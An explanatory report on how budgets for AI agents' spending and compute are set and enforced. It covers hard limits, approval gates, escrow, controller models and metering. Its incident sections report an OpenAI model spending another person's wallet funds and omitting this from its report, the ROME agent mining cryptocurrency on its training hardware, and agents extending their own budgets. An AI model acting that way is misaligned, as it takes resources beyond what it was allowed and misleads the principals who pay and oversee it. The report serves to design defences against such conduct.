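# Limits and approval gates on AI agents' spending and compute, held by a person or third party

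## What does it mean for someone else to hold an AI agent's budget?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment card, with little or no human input between steps. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from other software in two ways. Agents act directly on the world, whereas a chatbot only talks to its user, and they can work from instructions that leave out many details. An agent can therefore spend money, and unless someone has set a limit, it also decides how much to spend on the task.

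An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for and whose money or computing power it uses. The agent's budget is the money, machine time or tokens it may use on a task. Tokens are units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, that model companies use to measure and bill the use of a language model. The budget's holder is the party that can enforce, raise or withdraw the agent's limit. The holder is often the principal, as when a company sets an agent's limit in its own account settings, but it can also be a third party, such as a bank or a cloud provider.

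Whether someone else holds an agent's budget depends on what the agent is able to do, not on its instructions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on blockchain payments, explains that in the standard design of a digital wallet, whoever has the private key has complete control of the funds. An agent with that key, or with the number of a shared company card, therefore controls the money itself. The paper recommends delegated authority instead, with spending caps, lists of approved counterparties and a way to revoke access in an emergency. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment in which agents do AI research, applies the same idea to computing power. The agent works through outside services, which check the remaining balance before executing each call. Once the balance runs out, the agent can't use any more computing power, and the services stop even a training run already in progress.

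A ceiling of that kind, enforced outside the agent, is a hard limit. A soft limit is one that the agent is told about but that nothing outside it enforces. *Agent Contracts* (2026) makes the same distinction. Soft enforcement puts the remaining budget into the agent's prompt and relies on its cooperation, while hard enforcement uses an external monitor that halts the agent however it behaves. Spending alerts are neither kind of limit, because they report money that has already been spent, as *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) observes from posts by users of the agent OpenClaw.

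An agent still has to use its own judgement under a hard limit. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts a budget, which an agent has to reason about, with the limits an operating system puts on a program, which apply regardless of what the program is for. An agent with $500 and a large job must decide what to do first and what to leave out.

### What the agent buys and what it uses up

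Agents cost money in two ways. *How to set spending controls for AI agents* (Bollé, 2026), a guide from the spending-control vendor Moss, separates the goods and services an agent buys (a subscription, a flight, an office purchase) from the cost of running it (tokens, computing power, charges for outside software). Moss has a product to sell, but the distinction holds because controlling one cost does not limit the other. An agent within its token quota can still buy the wrong thing, and its model bill can grow even if it buys only from approved merchants.

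The price of a purchase is usually known beforehand, but the cost of an agent's model use mostly is not. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents built on eight models attempt each of 500 software-repair problems four times. Runs on the same problem differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, although on average the most expensive of the four runs cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. The models systematically underestimated their own token use, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer current, and later ones may forecast better. But one cause of the high bills is the way such agents work. At every step the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, so a run that wanders is billed repeatedly for the same text.

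An agent can hand parts of its work to sub-agents, which multiplies token use because each sub-agent uses tokens of its own. Anthropic, which earns money from the tokens its coding agent Claude Code uses, estimates in its documentation that teams of agents use about seven times the tokens of a standard session when members work in planning mode. Anthropic also advertises, on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a model that can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents.

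A limit on a parent agent would mean very little if every sub-agent came with a fresh allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents under fixed protocols, addresses this by subtracting each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. This depends on correct accounting. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by assigning a negative one to a sub-agent. The developers fixed this in the next release.

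Overspending can happen without bad intent, even on an ordinary task. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports an anecdote from colleagues about one student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget.

### An archive to index

The example used throughout is a company that asks an agent to index its archive of ten thousand documents so that staff can search it by supplier, date and subject. The agent needs model tokens, rented machines to turn scanned pages into text, and one paid dataset, a $120 register of company names. The job is invented, but the token prices are Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2, which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

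If the files are clean, each document takes about 1,500 tokens to read and 50 to describe. The total is 15 million tokens in and half a million out, which costs $140. If the archive is mostly poor scans, the agent has to read pages several times and write out corrected text, which raises the total to 50 million tokens in and 4 million out, or $560. The machines also cost more.

| State of the files | Tokens | Machines | Dataset | Honest bill |
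|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | $140 | $40 | $120 | $300 |
| Some scans | $280 | $100 | $120 | $500 |
| Mostly poor scans | $560 | $220 | $120 | $900 |

The honest bill is what a careful agent has to spend to finish the job. Neither the company nor the agent knows at the start which row applies, because the agent learns what state the files are in only as it opens them.

Two opposite things can go wrong. In a runaway run, the agent keeps consuming resources without getting closer to finishing, for instance by retrying the same corrupt file all night. In a false stop, a limit or a refusal halts work that the company would have wanted finished. At the $500 mark, a run that is working through an archive of poor scans can look much like a runaway run, because both have used $500 and need more.

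### Four designs

A *hard limit* stops all spending at a set amount. Suppose the company sets it at $500. The agent finishes if the files are clean or include some scans. If the scans are poor, it halts partway through, and the company either receives an extension request (a request for more budget once a limit has been reached) or is left with an incomplete index. The reason for having the limit is that it also stops a runaway run at $500.

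An *approval gate* holds an agent's action until an approver accepts or rejects it. Chan and colleagues describe the general form as an oversight layer, with a monitor that detects when intervention is needed and an interface through which a person or a trusted automated system can intervene. The payments company Stripe uses an approval gate in its *Link Agent Wallet*. The agent requests a specific purchase and receives a single-use payment credential only after the customer approves. If the archive agent must ask before buying the dataset and before each further $100 of tokens and machine time, it makes three requests when the files are clean and nine when the scans are poor. It can finish in either case if someone answers, but a runaway run can also continue for as long as the approver keeps approving requests.

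In *escrow*, a holder keeps resources and releases them only when an agreed condition is met. The company might set aside $900, with the holder releasing $300 at the start, $200 once a sample of index entries passes a check, and the last $400 after another check. An agent working slowly through poor scans can still receive the full sum if its entries pass, but one stuck on a corrupt file has no new entries to check, so the holder returns the remainder to the company.

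Under *full restriction* the agent can propose spending or compute use but can't carry out either. The archive agent names the dataset it wants and specifies the machines and the processing job, and an employee buys the dataset, rents the machines and starts the job. The agent can spend almost none of the company's money on its own, but the employee now does a fair share of the work. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe this drawback in general terms in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, noting that an agent that can only make suggestions leaves the work to its user. The restriction also doesn't bring spending to zero, since the agent uses tokens to write its proposals and someone has to allot those in advance.

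Companies can combine the designs. A $500 hard limit with an approval gate on the dataset is a perfectly ordinary arrangement.

### Whose hands does the limit tie?

Escrow also appears in the literature on commitment devices, which are arrangements made now that remove or penalise a choice someone might make later. The standard illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. In the translation hosted by the Perseus Digital Library, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing no passing sailor has resisted. He has his men tie him to the mast, orders them to tie him tighter if he begs, and stops their ears with wax. When the singing starts, he signals to them to free him, and two of them add more rope. The crew are like budget holders who turn down an extension request because the person making it had earlier told them to.

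Most spending limits on an agent are imposed by someone else, unlike the ropes Ulysses asked to be tied with. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's criticism that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth about constitutions than his own earlier view. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The archive agent is in the rowers' position because it never asked for its cap.

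Chan and colleagues discuss commitment devices, which an agent could use to bind itself when dealing with other agents. These devices help when two parties would both gain from a deal but neither can credibly promise to do its part. Examples include escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts, in which each contributor pays only if enough others do, as on Kickstarter. In the near term, they expect the most from software, particularly smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money when set conditions are met. One agent can publish such a contract, and the other can verify it before relying on it.

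The same paper lists several weaknesses. A smart contract can only act on facts that reach it through a reliable digital connection, which rules out many terms about the physical world. If the commitment is a change to the agent's own weights that makes it take a certain action, the user can shut the agent down. And an agent that misunderstands its user may commit funds to a project the user does not support. That last weakness seems the most important here, because the funds belong to the principal. If the archive agent locks up $120 in favour of the dataset's seller, the company can no longer spend that money.

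An agent's bare promise to stay under a limit is worth even less. *Empty Commitments* (2026) points out that whether an agent can keep a promise about later action depends on its set-up, including whether it can act after its turn ends and whether it keeps any memory between sessions. An agent that promises on Monday to stay under $500 but has no record of the promise on Tuesday has not committed itself to anything. Agents often break agreements even when they have the terms in front of them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over simulated weeks of changing prices and spoiled stock, with nothing to enforce the terms. The agents breached their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes. Instructions or institutional incentives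 against breach reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, and the agents earned noticeably less. The rates for supply contracts may not carry over to budgets, but even the lowest would be high for a spending limit. The law offers little help either, because an agent is not a legal entity and, as Ciliberto and colleagues remark, assigning it legal obligations would not by itself give it a reason to care about breaking them.

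Designers of actual controls generally do not ask for the agent's agreement. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for multi-agent systems, fixes six ceilings at the start of a session, including one on compute cost, and describes them as "non-negotiable by the agent". With the wallet Stripe announced in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a person reviews each request, and Stripe plans to let users set spending limits later. The principal imposes most limits in use this way, and the agent commits to nothing. Such limits are commitments only where the principal has also restricted itself, either to guard against its own later wishes or to benefit outsiders.

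A spending cap can guard against the principal's own later wishes. In *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the economics, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) count an arrangement as a commitment device only if the person who enters into it is also the source of the risk. A cap that guards against the agent's mistakes does not qualify. It would qualify if the manager set it at $500 because they expected to weaken later, for example on Thursday evening, when the agent has stopped two-thirds of the way through the index due on Friday and another $200 looks like a small price. The cap's terms are the same in both cases, so whether it is a commitment device depends on the manager's motive, as Bryan and colleagues stress.

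Most caps do very little against this sort of pressure. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code prompts users on individual plans to raise or remove their spend limit when they reach it and still have credits. For organisations that use Claude in Slack, Anthropic describes a monthly limit that an administrator can change at any time. Bryan and colleagues place commitments on a scale from hard, where breaking them carries a real penalty, to soft, where the consequence is only psychological. A cap that the agent cannot exceed can still be a very soft commitment for the person who set it.

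Making a budget harder to raise is not technically difficult. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of Elster's book, lists ways in which people restrict themselves: they remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. A company could require a second signature or a day's wait for any increase. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires a biometric check before anyone can raise a budget. This stops the agent, and probably a thief, but it delays an authorized manager by only a few seconds.

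It also isn't clear that the manager should want a stronger commitment. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of her training run. The promise helps her if she judged the costs and benefits correctly before setting out, but hurts her if she can judge them better mid-run, when she can feel her knees. Similarly, the archive manager knows more by Thursday, when the agent has opened most of the files, but is also more tempted to raise the limit. If the files are poor scans, $900 was the right figure all along and holding to $500 stops the work wrongly. If the agent has been retrying one file since Wednesday, the manager was right to set the limit at $500. Experiments with people's savings accounts offer evidence on how strict such a commitment should be.

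Bryan and colleagues exclude arrangements with a strategic purpose towards others, so their definition does not cover a limit meant to reassure outsiders. For Chan and colleagues, reassuring outsiders is the whole purpose. The two literatures use one term for nearly opposite things, and it is easy to confuse the two meanings when discussing agents.

Ciliberto and colleagues give a worked example of the outward-facing kind. A family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps travel spending at €2,000. A separate €300 for the agency is held in escrow inside a controlled program, which both sides inspect before signing and a third party can run. Every action the agent takes must come with a machine-checkable proof that it stays within the contract. When the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted, the program pays the agency,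 and the family has no further say. If the consulate refuses the visa, or thirty days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

The archive company would need something similar if it hired another firm's indexing agent instead of running its own. The firm would want to know that the money exists and that the company cannot withhold it once the index is done, and the company would want to avoid paying for half an index. Neither a cap in the company's own settings nor an account it can empty by itself would assure the firm, because the company controls both. For this purpose, the budget holder has to be someone other than the principal, or at least a mechanism that the principal cannot override alone.

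## Can an agent, or a second model, manage the budget itself?

Someone has to set an agent's budget, notice when the agent reaches it and decide whether to allow more. A company with hundreds of agents would rather not pay people to do this. If an agent could watch its own spending and stop once further work was no longer worth the money, a soft limit would be enough. Otherwise, a second model might decide on the principal's behalf whether to allow more.

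Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) is the most direct test of both arrangements. It concludes that control belongs outside the agent, which suits Ramp's business of selling spending controls. But Ramp Labs publishes enough figures for readers to check its claims, and in one place the figures contradict the text.

### The agent as its own budget holder

Ramp Labs ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The agent had only a command line and started each task with 50,000 tokens. Once it had used them all, it needed approval to continue. Without approval, the run stopped and the task was left unfinished.

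The researchers first added a live count of used and remaining tokens to the agent's prompt, with a warning that exceeding the budget would end the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from models of several families, no agent mentioned the budget. Neither average token use nor the number of turns changed meaningfully, though token use should have fallen if the agents had taken note of the count without mentioning it. Telling the agent that its score would drop as it used more tokens also had no effect. The researchers then added a tool for requesting more budget, and the agent never used it in over 5,000 turns.

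Ramp Labs next required the agent, on reaching its token limit, to either extend its own budget or end the run. The agent extended 97 per cent of the time when the prompt presented extension as the default, and 79 per cent of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. Even at the lower rate, such a limit would stop only about one run in five. Ramp Labs does not report whether the runs the agent ended were the hopeless ones. The effect of the wording suggests that many were not, since rephrasing a prompt does not change the state of the code.

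Ramp Labs suspects that these models never learned in training what a token costs. It also gives two reasons why the agent extended its own runs so readily. Earlier research found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own work, and an agent told to finish a task has no incentive to stop, because stopping guarantees failure. The missing incentive looks like the deeper problem, because even an agent that correctly put its chance of success at one in ten would lose nothing by continuing to spend someone else's money.

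### A second model as approver

Ramp Labs then moved the decision from the agent to a separate model, the controller. When the agent reached its limit, it paused until the controller approved or refused more spending. The controller received the task and a snapshot of the work, including the tokens used, files changed, tests run and commands executed, but not the agent's assessment of its own progress.

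The researchers gave the controller one point for approving more budget if the agent would then succeed, none if it would fail, and half a point for refusing in either case. The average score for approving therefore equals the agent's probability of success with more budget, so the controller should approve when that probability is above one half. The test set had 100 runs that had reached the limit, and half of them would succeed with more budget, so a controller that approved everything, refused everything or guessed would be right about half the time.

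Six models acted as the controller. The approval rates in this table are calculated from Ramp Labs' separate accuracy figures for runs that would succeed and runs that would fail.

| Controller | Correct, snapshot only | Approved, snapshot only | Correct, with bad advice | Correct, with good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 59% | 20% | 84% |
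| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 55% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 56% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 53% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 55% | 34% | 90% |

Given only the snapshot, the controllers were right in 49 to 67 per cent of cases. Over 100 cases, random guessing could easily score between 40 and 60 per cent, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly beat chance. The controllers approved 53 to 59 per cent of the runs, when the right figure was 50. Ramp Labs' own figures therefore contradict its claim that four of the six models approved in almost every case out of optimism. The controllers erred because they could not tell promising runs from hopeless ones. GPT-5.4, for example, approved 58 per cent of the runs that would succeed and 60 per cent of those that would fail.

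They could do the arithmetic. When the researchers gave them the true odds for each run, all six made the right decision every time. Telling them only that about half of such runs succeed helped little, which is unsurprising because the scoring rule makes approval and refusal worth the same at even odds.

The researchers also added a short recommendation from "a colleague". Good advice raised accuracy to between 64 and 100 per cent, and bad advice lowered it to between 6 and 52 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini followed the bad advice in 94 of 100 cases. A warning that the advice might be mistaken helped only slightly. Opus 4.6 was the hardest to mislead but gained the least from good advice.

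An agent that requests an extension usually gives reasons, such as "only a few hundred documents left," but those reasons come from the party that would receive the money. Ramp Labs did not show the controller the agent's own assessment, so it did not test how the controller responds to one. Because one sentence from a colleague swayed these models so much, a company would be safer showing the controller the logs without the agent's argument for more money.

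The experiment used a threshold of one half, but real budgets will have a different one. A principal should compare the cost of an extension with the value of the finished work multiplied by the chance of finishing. Suppose a complete index is worth $2,000 to the archive company, half an index is worth nothing, and the agent needs another $400. The company should then approve at any chance above 20 per cent, regardless of the $500 it has already spent. If its runs succeeded as often as those in the test set, it would do quite well by approving every request, and a controller would be useful only for identifying runs with almost no chance of finishing. The controllers in the study were not good at that. Ramp Labs did not show people the same snapshots, so its figures don't show whether human approvers would choose better.

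### Knowing when a run is failing

The controllers mainly lacked an estimate of the odds, and the agent doing the work is the obvious source for one. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can supply it. They recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more budget it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repair and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

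In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more of the budget the task would use more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, predictions that the task was still feasible stayed above 70 per cent even after the agent had used 60 per cent of its budget, and the models typically predicted failure only in the last fifth.

Models that solve more tasks are not necessarily better at estimating the remaining cost. Across the tasks, the correlation between success and estimate quality was only about 0.35. In software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58 per cent, but the true remaining cost fell within Opus's estimated range only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.2.

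For money spent in the warehouse, multiplying the average spend per turn so far by the number of turns left often predicted the remaining spend about as well as the models did. The archive company could do the same with documents. If the agent has spent $312 on tokens and machines for the first 4,000 files, the remaining 6,000 will cost about $468 at the same rate. With the $120 dataset, the total comes to $900, and the company knows this before the agent reaches its $500 limit. The estimate will be too low if the worst scans are at the end, but it does not depend on the agent's own estimate of its progress.

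The agents' estimates still have some use. A rule that Lin and colleagues tested, which stopped a run once the model declared the task impossible, saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs. It also stopped a few runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A budget holder therefore has good reason to take an agent's report that it cannot finish much more seriously than a report that it can.

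### Prompting and training for thrift

Ramp Labs' token counter had no effect, but a similar device worked in an earlier study. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a fixed number of searches and page visits. After each search or visit, a "Budget Tracker" showed the agent how many it had used and how many remained. Unlike Ramp Labs' counter, the tracker came with guidance on how to behave at different budget levels.

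The headline saving of 31.3 per cent comes from comparing two runs that differ in their call limits as well as in the tracker. On a set of difficult web-search questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool answered 12.8 per cent correctly at 6.8 cents a question. Without the tracker and with a limit of 100 calls per tool, it answered 12.6 per cent correctly at 9.9 cents. With a limit of 10 calls but no tracker, it spent less than in either run, at 5.2 cents a question, and answered 10.3 per cent correctly.

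| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Limit per tool | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |

So at the same limit, the tracker made the agent spend more and do better. Liu and colleagues designed it for agents that give up too early, which is nearly the opposite problem from runaway spending. With 100 searches available, the agent without a tracker made about 14 on average, then stopped because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. The experiments also enforced a hard limit throughout, stopping the process whenever a tool's allowance ran out. The study therefore shows that a visible budget can help an agent use its allowance well, but not that an agent would stay within the allowance if nothing stopped it.

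Other research covers budgets for a single answer, where a model only has to decide how long to reason. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains a model to respond to markers that appear in its output as it uses up each eighth of its allowance. In tests with allowances from 500 to 10,000 tokens, the researchers' software still cut the reasoning off at the limit and left 50 tokens for the answer. In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, Li, Zhao and Zhang (2025) steer a model towards a target length without retraining it. Its accuracy on mathematics problems stayed competitive while it used 63 per cent of the usual reasoning tokens. An agent has a harder task because it must divide one budget over many steps without knowing what the later ones will require.

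The strongest reply to Ramp Labs comes from researchers at Apple and Oxford. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two small models to work within whatever budget the prompt stated. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. At every turn the model saw its total and remaining budget. The researchers then compared eleven ways of rewarding it, and three of them show why an agent might or might not learn to stop:

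| Outcome | Task success only | "Gate" | "Gate-Neg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds over budget | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails over budget | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An agent rewarded only for task success has no incentive to avoid overspending. Under Gate, an over-budget success earns nothing, but an agent that expects to fail still has no reason to stop early, because failure scores zero however much it spends. Gate-Neg gives it a reason to stop, but also treats an over-budget success as worse than giving up. A company that would gladly pay $520 for an index it had budgeted at $500 would not want its agent to give up just to avoid the extra $20. Some of the other rewards avoid this problem by increasing the penalty gradually with the size of the overspend.

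Lamb and colleagues found that training models with penalties for overspending substantially improved how often they succeeded within budget and how often they stayed within budget unaided. They did better than both untrained models and models trained on task success alone. All the models could see their budgets, so seeing a budget was not enough. That fits Ramp Labs' guess about why its counter failed. Ramp Labs told its agent that the score would fall with each token, but did not train the agent on that score. Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance, while a smoother penalty, which rises along an S-shaped curve once spending passes the limit, most often produced the most successes within budget.

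The training carried over to new budgets and, when the limit was on the number of steps, to a new set of tasks. But the researchers trained a separate model for each environment and each kind of resource, so their results do not show that an agent trained to save tokens will also limit its spending in dollars. The models were also small, at 4 and 9 billion parameters, though larger ones are getting similar training. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 used stepped rewards to train it to work at several levels of effort. Agents newer than GPT-5.4 may well take a budget into account more than Ramp Labs found.

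Training can improve forecasts too, though less evenly. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples and raised its accuracy at predicting whether a task was still feasible from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Predicting the cost was harder to learn. Even after further reinforcement learning, only 47 per cent of the model's predicted ranges contained the true figure.

A trained agent will probably waste less and reach its limit less often. The limit is still soft, though, because a learned habit can fail in a situation that training did not cover.

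### Agents that overspent

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes one such failure, which involved no attacker, in a report on AI risk. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to outside software in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

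Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, traces the problem to a corrupted value that the agent met while reconciling a financial company's ledger. According to Churchill, the tool the agent used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping. Churchill writes for Workloft, a company that runs its own agents, and cites Mandiant's report, but Help Net Security's article does not include these details.

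Judging by the bill, the agent made about 250 calls a minute at a little over $3 each. At that rate, a $500 hard limit would have stopped it in under a minute, before a person could have read an alert.

It is hard to say how common such bills are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which agents did real damage. It includes runaway bills under financial harm, but gives 19 incidents for that category in the text and 10 in the chart. On either figure, deleted data and code were far more common.

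A large bill doesn't prove a fault, either. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a bill 26 times the ledger agent's and presents it as the price of running coding agents at scale. A budget holder who saw only the totals would have worried about the larger bill, when the smaller one was the problem.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had charged fees to someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test in June. The model was updating a cryptocurrency trading application and had to pay a small fee to publish some programs on a test network, where the currency has no real monetary value. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios* (2026), the testers had not given the model a funded wallet, and it found and used the other wallet after failing to get free test currency.

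The model's written reasoning shows that it considered whether it had permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes it as deciding that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its own judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission. The model's final answer left out where the money had come from, and OpenAI did not discover the payment until September. The sum was worthless, but a principal who relied on the agent's own report of its spending would never have learned of the payment.

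This is one of 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page, and most of the others that Forlini describes involve data or access to systems. The payment shows that an agent can take money it has no right to without anyone asking it to, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

An agent can divert computing power in the same way. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, an agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its own training. Nobody had instructed or authorised it to do so.

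### Faults and resource-seeking

These cases look alike on a bill, but they have different explanations. The ledger agent used access that its owner had given it, and its thousands of calls brought the task no closer to completion. This was a fault, and it was costly only because nothing stopped it. The model in OpenAI's test went beyond what its testers had provided, but it used the money for exactly what the task required. ROME is harder to classify because it took resources without permission, but mining cryptocurrency was not part of its task.

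The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known versions of a general argument that capable agents will tend to do what OpenAI's model did. Whatever an agent's goal is, money and computing power usually make it easier to achieve. An agent that is good at choosing means to its ends will therefore try to get more of both, and to keep what it has, even if nobody taught it to value them. This is called the instrumental argument for resource acquisition, because the agent wants the resources as a means to something else. Applied to budgets, it implies that an agent about to run out of tokens has a reason to get more, and that a spending limit is an obstacle to finishing its task. Ramp Labs makes the same point on a small scale when it compares refusing more budget to self-sabotage.

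The main objection to this argument is that an agent will not necessarily pursue resources just because they would be useful to it. The agent's goal might include staying within its limits, or the resources might not be worth the trouble and the risk of getting caught. More basically, a trained model may simply repeat whatever behavior earned rewards in training, rather than work out the best means to an end.

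Ramp Labs' results give this objection some support. Its agent would fail if it ran out of tokens, and it had a tool for requesting more but never used it. GPT-5.4 mostly behaved as though the budget did not exist. When the agent had to choose whether to extend its budget or give up, it gave up in 21 per cent of cases under neutral wording. An agent that consistently pursued its task would have asked early and extended every time.

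The OpenAI incident suggests the opposite, since the model lacked funds and looked for them unprompted. But training could explain that as well. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on another incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Bengio argues that when an automated grader misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. A model that had been rewarded for getting around obstacles might treat a lack of money as another obstacle, even if it had no broader drive to acquire resources.

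If agents overreach because graders rewarded it, then better grading and penalties like those of Lamb and colleagues should make it rarer. If they overreach because they pursue goals competently, it should become more common as agents improve, and a penalty on metered spending might teach them to look for unmetered resources. The wallet incident fits either explanation. A cap on OpenAI's own account would not have prevented it, because the model had no funds and spent someone else's money.

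## How does a hard limit work, and what does it miss?

A hard limit can only stop spending that passes through it, as the wallet incident showed. A budget holder therefore has to make sure the agent has no other way to pay, usually by keeping the card number or private key away from it. In the arrangement that the wallet company Fireblocks documents, the agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks refuses any that break the customer's rules. Fireblocks sells this service, but it acknowledges in its documentation that the agent's own code contains no spending limit.

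*AESP*, the proposed payment protocol for agents, depends on the same condition. Its guarantees are void if the agent can reach the signing function directly. The running totals must also be stored where the agent can't write to them, because an agent that can edit its own balance effectively has no limit.

### From request to recorded cost

A careful meter would handle the archive agent's purchase of the $120 company register in five steps:

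1. The agent asks to buy the register.
2. The meter works out the most the purchase could cost and compares that with the balance.
3. If the balance is large enough, the meter reserves the $120 so that no other request can use it.
4. The purchase goes ahead.
5. The meter records the true cost and returns whatever part of the reservation was left over.

The meter needs to get the price from a source other than the agent. *AESP* reads the amount and payee from the payment it is about to sign and ignores the agent's description. If it relied on that description, an agent could announce a $5 payment and send $500.

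Failed actions can also cost money, which makes the true cost harder to record. Microsoft charges for a model request that times out or triggers a content filter, provided its service did some processing. A meter that counted only successful calls would record less than the amount billed, and the gap would be largest for an agent stuck in a loop of errors. Similarly, if the meter signs a payment and then gets no response, the seller may still have the money. *AESP* releases a reservation only when signing fails, because an agent with a signed payment could send it at any time.

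### Costs that arrive late

Some meters skip the reservation. They check that money is left, let the call run and deduct the cost afterwards. Say the archive agent has spent $495 of its $500 and makes a call that turns out to cost $12. The meter allows the call because $5 is left, and total spending reaches $507.

The provider reports a call's total token use only when the call is over, which *Agent Contracts* treats as a basic limitation of language-model calls. The paper's framework can enforce a limit on the number of calls or steps exactly, but the paper describes its limit on cost as approximate. In one trial, a sub-agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

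Reserving the maximum cost before each call prevents the overrun. The meter can count the input tokens before sending them and set a maximum output length. At the archive's prices, 400,000 input tokens cost $3.20 and an output of up to 220,000 tokens costs up to $8.80. The call could therefore cost $12, so a meter with $5 left must either refuse it or allow a shorter output. After the input is paid for, the remaining $1.80 buys 45,000 output tokens. *Concordat* shortens the output, capping each response at the number of tokens left in the budget.

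Both options have drawbacks. A meter that reserves the maximum will refuse some calls that would have cost only $4, and a response cut off after 45,000 tokens may be useless even though the company has paid for it. I still expect most budget holders to accept these drawbacks, because the losses are small and occur only near the limit.

Reservation is easiest when the price can be calculated from the request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out quantum computers by the job, and the cost depends on how many repetitions the customer orders. If a student accidentally orders too many, AWS rejects the job before it runs.

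### Limits on amounts, payees and machines

A single total is only one kind of limit. The table shows settings the archive company might choose, assuming a machine rents for $2 an hour.

| Limit | Setting | Stops | Still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | $150 | One $2,000 purchase | A hundred $5 purchases |
| Per period | $200 a day | $500 spent overnight | $200 every day for a month |
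| Per task | $500 | An index that costs $900 | A second task with its own $500 |
| Permitted payees | The register's seller | Payment to a stranger | The wrong register from the right seller |
| Machine count | 5 | Renting 50 machines | 5 machines left on for 30 days, at $7,200 |
| Machine time | 110 hours | Machines left on for a month | 50 machines for two hours |
| Parallel jobs | 20 | 1,000 jobs at once | 20 at a time, indefinitely |

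Each limit in the table allows something that another would stop, so companies generally need several. A $150 limit per transaction would have allowed every call the ledger agent made, but a daily limit would have stopped the agent early.

Fireblocks recommends combining a limit per transaction with an hourly or daily one. As a simpler safeguard, it also recommends keeping only a small working balance in the agent's account and topping it up on a schedule. The agent can't spend more than the account holds, even if the other rules are badly set.

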